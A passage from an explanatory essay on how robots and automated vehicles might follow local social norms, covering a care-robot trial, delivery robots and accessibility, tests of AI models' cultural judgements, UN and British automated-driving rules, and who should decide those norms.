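| Robot with knowledge of the resident's culture | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

Residents with the culturally informed robot differed significantly from those without a robot on only one of twelve health measures. They did better on that measure, mainly because the scores of residents without a robot fell. If the robot had no effect and the twelve measures were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant difference.

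The comparison between the two robots matters more for the question of local norms, and it showed no significant advantage from cultural knowledge. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two differences between the robots as close to significant. But the figures they give for one of these, overall mental health, also appear in their results table as a comparison with residents who had no robot.

Residents also rated their robot's cultural competence out of 28. After one week, the informed robot averaged 20.8 and the generic one 19.5; after two weeks, they averaged 22.4 and 21.3. Individual ratings varied by several points, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that residents noticed the difference.

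The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. *The CARESSES study protocol* set a target of 45 residents, 15 from each culture, but only 33 completed the trial, three of them Japanese. The trial also tested conversation more than movement. For safety, the robot stayed where the researchers had put it, and residents told the researchers if they wanted it closer or further away, so nobody had to infer the right distance from a resident's culture.

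### The risk of stereotyping

A wrong guess about football is only briefly awkward. But a resident of Indian background whose robot keeps bringing up Bollywood films may reasonably feel that its designers thought of a nationality and not a person. One inference can also lead to others. In the trial, if a resident said they liked sumo, the informed robot raised its estimate that they would like other parts of Japanese culture. That makes sense if the resident grew up in Osaka, but not if they just like wrestling. Some critics argue more broadly that stereotypes already pervade social robotics, and that present methods of storing knowledge in software can't represent something as changeable as culture.

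The CARESSES residents had named their own culture, but a robot in a hotel lobby can't rely on people doing so and would have to guess from faces, clothes or accents. Even guessing correctly would help little. Suppose a robot serves equal numbers of people like the Arab and German participants. If it stops at 76 cm for everyone, it typically misses a person's preferred distance by about 25 cm. If it knows each person's group and uses the group's average, it misses by about 23 cm. If it misjudges the group more than a quarter of the time, it does worse than if it stopped at 76 cm for everyone.

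Two centimetres are too little to justify sorting guests by apparent ethnicity, which many of them would resent more than a badly judged distance. Cultural defaults are easier to justify where groups differ greatly and individuals within them differ only a little, as with whether to enter a home in outdoor shoes, or where the person has chosen the default. Adjusting to the person also carries a privacy risk. The CARESSES position paper warns that the robot may end up storing names, health details and other sensitive information about a user's whole family.

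A care robot also needs to adjust to more than culture. *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care* recommends fitting Pepper to each individual's background, preferences, needs and level of cognition. A resident who hears badly may want the robot closer than people in their country usually prefer.

### Who makes way for a delivery robot?

Delivery robots have less chance to learn about individuals, because most of the people they pass are strangers who didn't order a delivery. Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed these robots on British streets and found that they got through largely because the people around them made small adjustments. Passers-by made room, often while hardly noticing the robot.

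Not everyone can do this. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot standing on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. The robot was waiting to cross, and the lights were changing while she was still in the road. The university suspended its trial of the robots after she described the incident.

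A stationary robot is usually harmless, but it can block people's way, which a designer who thought only about collisions would miss. Where it stops therefore matters as much as whether it stops. Suppose a pavement is 1.8 metres wide, a robot is 60 cm wide and a wheelchair user needs 90 cm (the sizes are illustrative). If the robot stops against the wall, it leaves 1.2 metres and the wheelchair user can get past. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 60 cm on each side, so most people on foot could squeeze by but the wheelchair user couldn't.

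A robot would not discover this problem by learning from passers-by. If it recorded a thousand encounters and people stepped aside in 990 of them, it could learn to expect that. The other ten might include everyone who used a wheelchair or a white cane. Disabled people may also avoid a street where robots have blocked them before, and the recordings would then no longer include them. Keeping dropped kerbs, doorways and a minimum width clear should therefore be one of the fixed limits, whatever most pedestrians in the city tolerate.

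### Can AI models judge good manners?

Robot developers have begun to use general AI models as a source of social knowledge, instead of rules learned from observation. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) showed 54 people photographs with three or four possible paths drawn on them and asked which path they would take. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, chose among the same paths, and in most scenes its two most frequent picks matched the people's most common choices. Such a match is easy to get by chance, because two paths picked at random from three or four would include the people's favourite half to two-thirds of the time.

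*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, with 4,968 questions about 60 crowded scenes that robots had recorded on a university campus. The questions covered where people were, how they moved, and whether a person and the robot were responding to each other. The best of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the same answer as a human respondent 62% of the time, while simple hand-written rules matched one 64% of the time. People agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so many of these questions had no agreed answer for a model to match.

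Those models are old, and newer ones may well do better. An error at this stage can still make an otherwise polite robot behave rudely. In an example from *Social-LLaVA* (2025), two general models advised a robot to keep going along a narrow passage, where it would have blocked somebody coming the other way.

A campus test also can't show whether a model would adapt to another country. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested this with text rather than robots. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

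The models' estimates varied too little between societies, with a spread 43% to 49% of that in the survey. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were more accepting. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings, averaged over the scenarios, was between 0.23 and 0.33. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation in that range would pick the more accepting of two societies about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

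The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, which is closer to what a robot needs to judge. Asking in the local language helped only modestly, and no model reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were close to those they gave for the United States. A company that relied on such a model to judge manners might believe it was adapting to local norms while applying something closer to a uniform, American-leaning standard. The survey samples were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 about students specifically made little difference.

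All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did. *Whose Norms?* (2026) similarly found that when cultural norms conflicted with personal preferences, people were often more flexible than models in everyday matters, for example by putting comfort before a public courtesy. A robot that followed such a model could be more formal than the people around it want.

Mistakes about touch are more serious than mistakes about formality. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) asked people from different cultures to judge a language model's designs for touch gestures between robots and people. The results suggest that gestures designed for one culture may break the norms of another. A robot can reasonably guess how far away to stand, but it should ask before touching anyone.

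### What slower movement changes

A robot that edges forward in a corridor can stop and back off if nobody makes room, whereas a car that tries to push in on a motorway and fails may crash. If a failed attempt does a quarter as much harm as a successful one does good, then by the merge formula the robot should try whenever the chance that people make room is above 20%. A robot can therefore learn what people will accept by trying, in situations where a car would need to know beforehand.

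The formula can give the wrong answer, though, if the developer leaves out small burdens on other people. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and 50 people step aside on each one. Crash records would not include those 50,000 small detours a day, and the people who make them get nothing in return.

Another advantage of robots is that the person can do some of the adjusting. If a robot stops at the longer of two plausible distances, anyone who finds it too far away can step forward, and the robot can learn that person's preference from the step. If it stops at the shorter distance, anyone who finds it too close has to move back, which may be impossible for a person in bed or with their back to a wall. Stopping at the longer distance also works for a group whose members want different distances. One cautious starting distance, adjusted to what each person does, would then suit most places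 without any national setting.

Conventions are different because no individual can set them. People stand on the left of escalators in Tokyo and on the right in Osaka. A luggage robot that moves between the two cities should follow the local custom in each, because following one passenger's preference could block the people behind.

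## Who may decide which norms a machine follows?

Few people would mind a luggage robot following the local custom on which side of an escalator to stand, even though nobody voted on it. It matters more who chooses the norms a self-driving car follows, because the car's behavior can delay or injure people who never agreed to share the road with it. Governments have already made part of that choice through treaties and national laws.

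### Horns and treaties

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a 1968 treaty whose members agree to keep their road rules broadly alike. Article 28 lets drivers sound the horn only to give warning so as to avoid an accident or, outside built-up areas, to alert a driver they are about to overtake. This rules out honking to thank or greet someone, or to prompt a driver who is slow to move off on green.

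The treaty therefore limits how a company's cars may use their horns in member countries. They may honk at a driver who is reversing into them, but not to thank someone, even where that is customary. The treaty hasn't made drivers' habits uniform, though. In the 2006 questionnaire, Greek drivers reported more honking in annoyance than drivers in the other five countries, even though Greece had been a member for years.

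Governments carry out the Convention through national law and can add rules of their own. In Britain, for example, drivers in built-up areas may not use the horn between 11.30 pm and 7 am unless another road user poses a danger. Britain joined the Convention only in 2019, and the United States hasn't joined. An amendment in force since 2022 lets an automated system take the place of a driver, but only in a country whose vehicle and traffic law the system complies with.

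### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which has legal force only where a government writes it into its own law. Twelve members, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global text and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

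Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly a month after the vote. But the United Nations' (2026) formal notice, dated 30 July, gave member countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. That points to about 30 January 2027, which fits the British government's expectation of early 2027.

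Manufacturers will have to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that their systems comply with traffic rules. They must also show that the systems are at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global text forbids driving that causes a collision but sets no numerical performance requirements. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that approval depends less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after launch and the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence. A company could therefore win approval without anyone measuring whether its cars merge in a way local drivers expect.

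One paragraph, on unreasonable disruption to traffic, does apply to merging. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a change that British officials proposed to the guidance on this paragraph in April 2026. The change was meant to make clear that a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. Without it, an approval authority could have read the rule as forbidding any merge that makes the driver behind slow down, which in dense traffic means nearly every merge. The guidance was still a draft that spring, with a revised version due in September.

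How much adjustment is "unreasonable" may depend on the place. Drivers who are used to easing off for a merging car lose little by doing so, but the same manoeuvre could cause hard braking where nobody expects it. The meaning of "competent and careful" may also vary by place. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it as the standard of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. British agencies have adapted their examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Examiners learn to judge driving in one country, so an international phrase would take on a national meaning.

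### Three questions for the British public

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, asked when an automated vehicle might depart from the written rules. Their *Summary of the Preliminary Consultation Paper* (2018) describes three habits of otherwise careful drivers.

One habit is slight speeding. Police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. Drivers also mount the pavement to avoid a child, make room for an ambulance or squeeze past an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street. One statute forbids driving on the pavement except in emergencies, while another, from 1835, forbids it in England and Wales without that exception. A driver with right of way may also edge forward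 when pedestrians keep crossing in front of the car, but this would be appalling if they had gathered around someone lying in the road.

The Commissions received 178 responses and published the results in *Analysis of Responses to the Preliminary Consultation Paper* (2019).

| Should an automated vehicle ever do this? | People and groups who addressed it | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 said yes |
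| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 said yes |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 said yes |
| Exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance | 123 | About 60 said never, and about as many said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 60 strongly against, about 30 in favour, mostly with conditions |

The argument over speed was largely about what the tolerance is for. Phil Goodwin, a professor of transport policy, pointed out that it allows for inaccurate old speedometers and brief lapses of attention, neither of which excuses a machine for speeding. The Crown Prosecution Service replied that a tolerance affects when the police act and doesn't permit anyone to speed. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, predicted that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed to make their cars attractive.

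The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists and found much more support for speeding than the ESRA survey, in which fewer than 5% of people found speeding in town acceptable. In the RAC poll, 68% would let an automated vehicle exceed the limit to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply on reaching a lower limit, and 85% in the interests of safety. The reason offered seems to make a large difference, though the RAC also asked only motorists.

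Insurers and lawyers mostly wanted automated vehicles to have the same options as a human driver, including mounting the pavement. Transport Systems Catapult thought swerving would very rarely be the best response on a 30 mph street, partly because the sensors might miss someone coming out of a garden. Disability Equality Scotland polled its own contacts, and 28 respondents (80%) said automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. A deaf or blind person there may have no warning that a car is about to pull onto the pavement to make way for an ambulance.

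Edging through pedestrians caused the most alarm. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, argued that a car can't make progress in a game of chicken with pedestrians unless it poses a small but credible threat. The consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety distinguished creeping forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching them. That distinction weakens Fox's argument, because pedestrians may move for a car that is noisy or awkward to walk around even if they are sure it will stop. Apollo also suggested, to provoke debate, that the car could spray water. Others wanted to make obstructing an automated vehicle a crime. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans objected to any law that would stop people crossing where they wish.

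The Commissions recommended no rule on any of the three habits. They concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code covering every situation, and suggested a standing forum where developers and regulators would work out how existing rules apply, including when a car may cross a white line. *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022) records that when the Commissions later consulted on the forum, 71 of 75 respondents agreed and none disagreed. Mobileye supported the forum but still thought a full digital code was possible, based on its own RSS formulas.

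A forum can decide how a car should treat a badly parked van without waiting for Parliament, but its decisions depend on who attends. Developers and manufacturers made up 15% of respondents to the 2018 consultation, and disability groups made up 2%. The Commissions wanted the forum to report back to the public and a wide range of interest groups, but this would help only if someone were required to act on what those groups said.

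### What the 2026 draft would allow

The Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. When deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to these principles, so they are weighty considerations rather than a list of offences. The Department for Transport began consulting on ten of them on 17 June 2026.

The draft comes close to settling the old question about speed. Under principle 1, self-driving vehicles should comply with traffic law, speed limits and the Highway Code, with no mention of the police tolerance. The draft would therefore not support a developer who set its cars to do 34 mph in a 30 zone because everyone else does. Cars could still mount the pavement in an emergency where the law and the Code allow it. The draft doesn't mention edging through pedestrians, so the more general principles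 about being predictable and considerate would apply.

Principle 1 also affects signals. Many British drivers flash their headlights to let someone go first, but the Highway Code tells them to flash only to show that they are there. So under the draft, an automated vehicle should not flash to give way. It could still learn what other drivers usually mean by a flash, as the drivers in the Norfolk workshops wanted.

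Principle 5, on predictability, includes "behaving in a way other road users understand", which supports following local habits. Where most drivers ignore a rule, a self-driving car might have to choose between obeying it and doing what other drivers expect, and the draft doesn't rank its principles.

Principle 10 comes closest to a policy on local norms. Under it, designers should "take account of the specificities of the territory where they will operate". If a company uses data from human drivers, the data should represent comparable locations and circumstances, and be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. A company could use recordings from London to decide how its cars pull out of side roads there, but recordings from Phoenix or of speeding London drivers would be poor substitutes.

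The wording excludes everything done by drivers who break rules, including their lawful behaviour. In an invented example, 60 of 100 drivers on a street keep to the speed limit and typically wait for a gap of 6 seconds before pulling out, while the other 40 speed and accept gaps of 4 seconds. The average gap is 5.2 seconds, but a car that learned only from the law-abiding drivers would wait for 6. The department may want that, but no law sets the size of the gap, so a filter for lawfulness would also make the car wait longer than the average driver there. A developer who discarded only the speeding would get a car closer to local custom.

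The draft protects people outside the car mainly through principle 6, under which automated vehicles should not cause a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Suppose a town has 400 injuries a year among people in cars and 100 among pedestrians, and a fleet changes these to 200 and 120. Total injuries fall from 500 to 320, but pedestrians are worse off. The total would hide this, and principle 6 gives the regulator a reason to look for it. But "disproportionate" is vague enough that someone could argue 20 more injuries among pedestrians are acceptable if there are 200 fewer among people in cars.

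### Who holds the power elsewhere

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states license drivers and write most traffic law. This division made sense when a manufacturer built the car and somebody else drove it, but how a driverless car drives is part of its design. When federal regulators pressed Tesla over its cars' rolling stops, for example, they used their power over defective vehicles, although state law imposed the duty to stop at the sign.

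The UN text could reduce states' power to decide how automated vehicles drive. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or to notify the UN if it can't. Federal law bars a state from keeping a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. If NHTSA adopted detailed rules on how software should interact with traffic, a state that wanted gentler merging might be unable to require it. The current text is so general that this may not happen soon.

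American cities have even less say. In California, state agencies issue robotaxi permits, so San Francisco's officials can complain when the vehicles block streets but can't license them.

Singapore avoids this problem because one government runs both the city and the country. In January 2019 it published guidance that ranks road rules by importance, with safety first and traffic flow second. The Law Commissions note that one of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car. A panel of developers and regulators with an independent chair works on such questions. British officials can't easily work as quickly because they have to consult three nations and hundreds of local authorities.

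If a ranking of rules is published in advance, developers know which rule should take priority when two conflict, and residents can object before the cars arrive. San Franciscans learned that Waymo's cars would cross a double line only when they saw it happen or read about it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Chinese researchers propose that automated vehicles obey the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where they operate. Their method for testing compliance covers 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, and China plans national provisions more detailed than the UN text. So many criteria leave a company less discretion, but they can cover only written rules, and many of the norms drivers follow when merging are unwritten.

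### Does a custom deserve deference?

Someone has to justify the choices that laws leave open. One argument for local adaptation is that customs reflect knowledge that no legislature has. Drivers at the Belgian junction without signs know which road is busier and what happens if they insist on their priority. They have tested their custom thousands of times and live with the results.

A custom may depend on people who never agreed to it, such as the cyclist who has to brake when a bus edges out of a side road. If a custom has lasted, that shows it works well enough for those with the power to change it.

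This reply shows that deference to custom should be a presumption people can overturn, but not that written law is always fairer, since legislatures neglect cyclists too. A company could start by following a custom and drop it when people show that it harms them. It would drop a custom of passing cyclists closely, because any cyclist could point to the danger, but keep harmless customs.

### Equal protection and local choice

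The Madrid cyclist who complained about getting less room than a cyclist in Toronto was appealing to equal protection. FiveAI, a British developer, proposed a workable version of this principle in its response to the 2018 consultation. It accepted that a system may perform differently for different groups, as long as everyone gets at least a common minimum of safety.

Communities often legitimately choose different levels of risk. One town may set a speed limit of 20 mph while its neighbour keeps 30 mph. People in the second town accept more danger in return for shorter journeys, and few would call that unjust. If towns may make this choice by law, a defender of local adaptation can ask why they may not also make it by custom.

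A council debates a speed limit, publishes it, and can lose an election over it, whereas nobody chose the custom in this way or can be voted out for it. The towns' example therefore supports letting places decide, but it doesn't justify a company in treating the way people drive there as a decision. Some of the risk also falls on people who had no vote in the town, such as children and visitors, which is a reason to keep FiveAI's minimum even where a council has voted.

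### What have voters authorised?

A company whose cars keep to the speed limit can point out that elected representatives made the rule. Critics can reasonably reply that legislators know the police ignore drivers doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone, and have let this continue for decades. Perhaps, then, legislators have authorised the limit that the police enforce. A fleet that kept to 30 mph would be following a rule that almost nobody, including the government, applies in practice.

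The reply is weaker than it seems, because police forces have limited time and imperfect equipment and so concentrate on the worst offenders. Leaving lesser offences unpunished doesn't make them permitted, just as a shop that doesn't prosecute small thefts hasn't given people permission to steal. Legislators could write the tolerance into law if they wanted it for machines, but the British government, which heard the arguments in 2019, has left it out of its draft.

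The appeal to democracy has a different problem when it comes to manners, because no legislature has voted on how long to wait at a merge. The bodies that come closest to setting such rules are remote from voters. The four secretaries who supported the UN drafting group came from the American Automotive Policy Council, the Japanese standards centre JASIC, the manufacturers' federation OICA and the engineers' association SAE International. Governments held the votes, but advocacy groups could also take part, and at a meeting in May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. A resident annoyed by pushy robotaxis, however, would struggle to influence such a meeting.

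### One driver and a thousand cars

People often forgive a driver who breaks a small rule but object when a company programs its cars to do the same. This might be prejudice against machines. A thousand automated cars that each speed once do about as much harm as a thousand people who each speed once, and the company has thought about it beforehand. If it's right for a careful driver to cross a solid line to pass a stopped truck, it seems odd to call it wrong for a machine that drives as safely.

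That reply is strong when the two situations really are the same. But one reason to forgive the driver is that he or she weighed the circumstances on the spot and took a personal risk. An engineer who writes the rule months earlier can't see the street and won't be in the crash. The engineer is also making a general rule, so people can reasonably ask for the kind of public justification they expect from legislators.

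Penalties meant for individuals also work badly on fleets. Suppose a taxi makes 20 trips a day, speeds on every trip, and saves time worth 10 pence each time. Suppose also that the police catch it on one trip in 5,000 (these figures are invented). In Britain, a speeding offence normally brings a fine of at least £100 and three penalty points, and a driver who collects 12 points within three years usually loses their licence. A human taxi driver would be caught about four times in three years, and would probably either stop speeding before the fourth offence or be banned.

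Now suppose a company runs 1,000 such taxis without drivers. They make 7.3 million trips a year and gain £730,000 by speeding. The police catch 1,460 of these trips, and the fines total £146,000. With no licence at stake, the company can treat the fines as a business expense and keep £584,000. The Law Commissions anticipated this sort of problem and recommended that a regulator be able to issue compliance orders, impose civil penalties and, in serious cases, suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The company would then have to weigh the £584,000 against the risk of losing the right to operate its 1,000 taxis.

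A company can also stop its whole fleet from speeding with one update, whereas no single driver can end a city's habit of speeding. Drivers can truthfully say that everyone else would keep speeding even if they stopped, but the company doesn't have that excuse for its own cars. It therefore bears more responsibility for what its fleet does than any one driver bears for the city's habit.

### Developer, city, regulator or passenger

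The four most likely decision-makers know different things and answer to different people.

| | Main advantage | Main weakness | Decisions that suit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the software and can change it quickly | Profits from faster trips | How a car carries out a manoeuvre within set limits |
| City | Knows its streets and hears from residents | Traffic crosses its borders | Stopping places, kerbs and customs at particular junctions |
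| National regulator | Can guarantee a minimum everywhere and refuse approval | Slow, with little local knowledge | Safety limits and exceptions to the law |
| Passenger | Knows their own comfort and needs | Other people bear much of the risk | Smoothness, temperature and a gentler ride |

Developers asked for discretion in the 2018 consultation. FiveAI, for example, wanted to leave open whether a given car could ever mount the pavement. Discretion makes sense for technical choices, because a regulator's detailed rules would soon be out of date, but it makes less sense for choices about who waits, because a car maker could then sell its customers an advantage over other road users. Fox reported informal conversations with a car maker whose brand stood for assertiveness and masculinity, and which had shown interest in making its vehicles behave that way towards other road users.

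The National Franchised Dealers Association thought that competition would improve developers' ethics. Competition rewards developers whose cars passengers like, but pedestrians aren't customers, so they can't switch to a competitor when a car crowds them at a crossing.

City officials are better placed than a national regulator to know that drivers at one junction treat the busier road as the main road, or that a robotaxi stopping outside a school blocks the only dropped kerb. But it would be confusing if they also set safety limits. Greater London alone has 33 local authorities, and a taxi crossing three of them might have to change its following distance twice. Commuters who live elsewhere also can't vote in those authorities' elections. A city could instead publish facts about its streets and ask for changes, while a national regulator set the safety limits and had to explain any refusal.

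The Law Commissions recommended that the safety regulator have a legal duty to engage with local traffic authorities, the emergency services, road user groups and experts. But their review didn't cover robots on pavements, so the recommendation wouldn't help a council that has problems with delivery robots.

Passengers have the weakest claim to decide how a car treats other road users. A passenger who is late for a flight gains from pushing in and bears only some of the risk. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, told the Law Commissions that a car should never exceed the speed limit at a user's request. Tesla's Mad Max profile offers users that kind of choice. The same objection doesn't apply to a passenger choosing a slower start or softer braking, as long as this doesn't hold up the people behind.

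### Publishing the rules and hearing complaints

People can judge a rule only if they know what it is, no matter who sets it. The Law Commissions also asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they put on human lives. Of 115 respondents, 71 said yes and 11 said no. The British motor industry's trade body thought such policies would be too abstract to be informative, and the Transport Planning Society expected them to be written mainly to ease buyers' consciences.

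Both criticisms are fair, but they apply more to statements of values than to descriptions of conduct. Richard Morris, of the government agency Innovate UK, suggested in a personal response that companies document how their vehicles should behave in various difficult situations, in enough detail for a crash investigator to check whether a car complied. If it did and the result was unacceptable, the company should change the rule. If it didn't, the software is at fault. Such a document could cover local manners by stating when a car crosses a solid line, how long it waits behind a stopped van and which settings differ between cities.

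Tesla's recall notice listed seven conditions for a rolling stop, which shows that a company can describe a driving habit precisely. People at the junctions where its cars made these stops would have found the list more useful before the cars started doing so.

If a company publishes exactly how long its cars will wait, people can take advantage of it, though they could also learn this by watching. A company may fear that rivals will copy its work, but it can publish what a car does at a merge without publishing the software. The National Physical Laboratory warned that developers might describe their policies in such different ways that nobody could compare them, so a regulator would have to specify which situations the descriptions must cover.

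People need a complaint procedure as well as publication, because they often discover a harm only after the cars arrive. Waymo quietened its San Francisco car park after neighbours complained, but it was free to ignore them. A resident with no contract with the company needs to be able to identify the car, get an answer by a deadline and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, appeal to someone who can order a change.

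Some developers argue that clearly labeling automated vehicles would make other road users behave differently around them, and the Delft experiments suggest they are right. But a person who can't tell that a car is automated won't know whom to complain to. An identification number that people can look up afterwards would allow complaints without making the car stand out in traffic.

The appeal body would also need power over conduct that breaks no law. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, the regulator would investigate traffic offences by automated vehicles, but a car can squeeze into every gap without committing one. The Commissions also recommended restorative conferences, where managers meet the people their company has harmed, and these might help. In their Australian example, senior managers of an insurance company visited remote Aboriginal communities where it had mis-sold policies.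 The managers came away ashamed, and the company agreed to compensate policyholders and hold an internal inquiry. The Commissions had deaths and serious injuries in mind, but a robotaxi company's managers might also learn about problems missing from their crash figures if they spent an afternoon at a junction with the cyclists who have to brake there.
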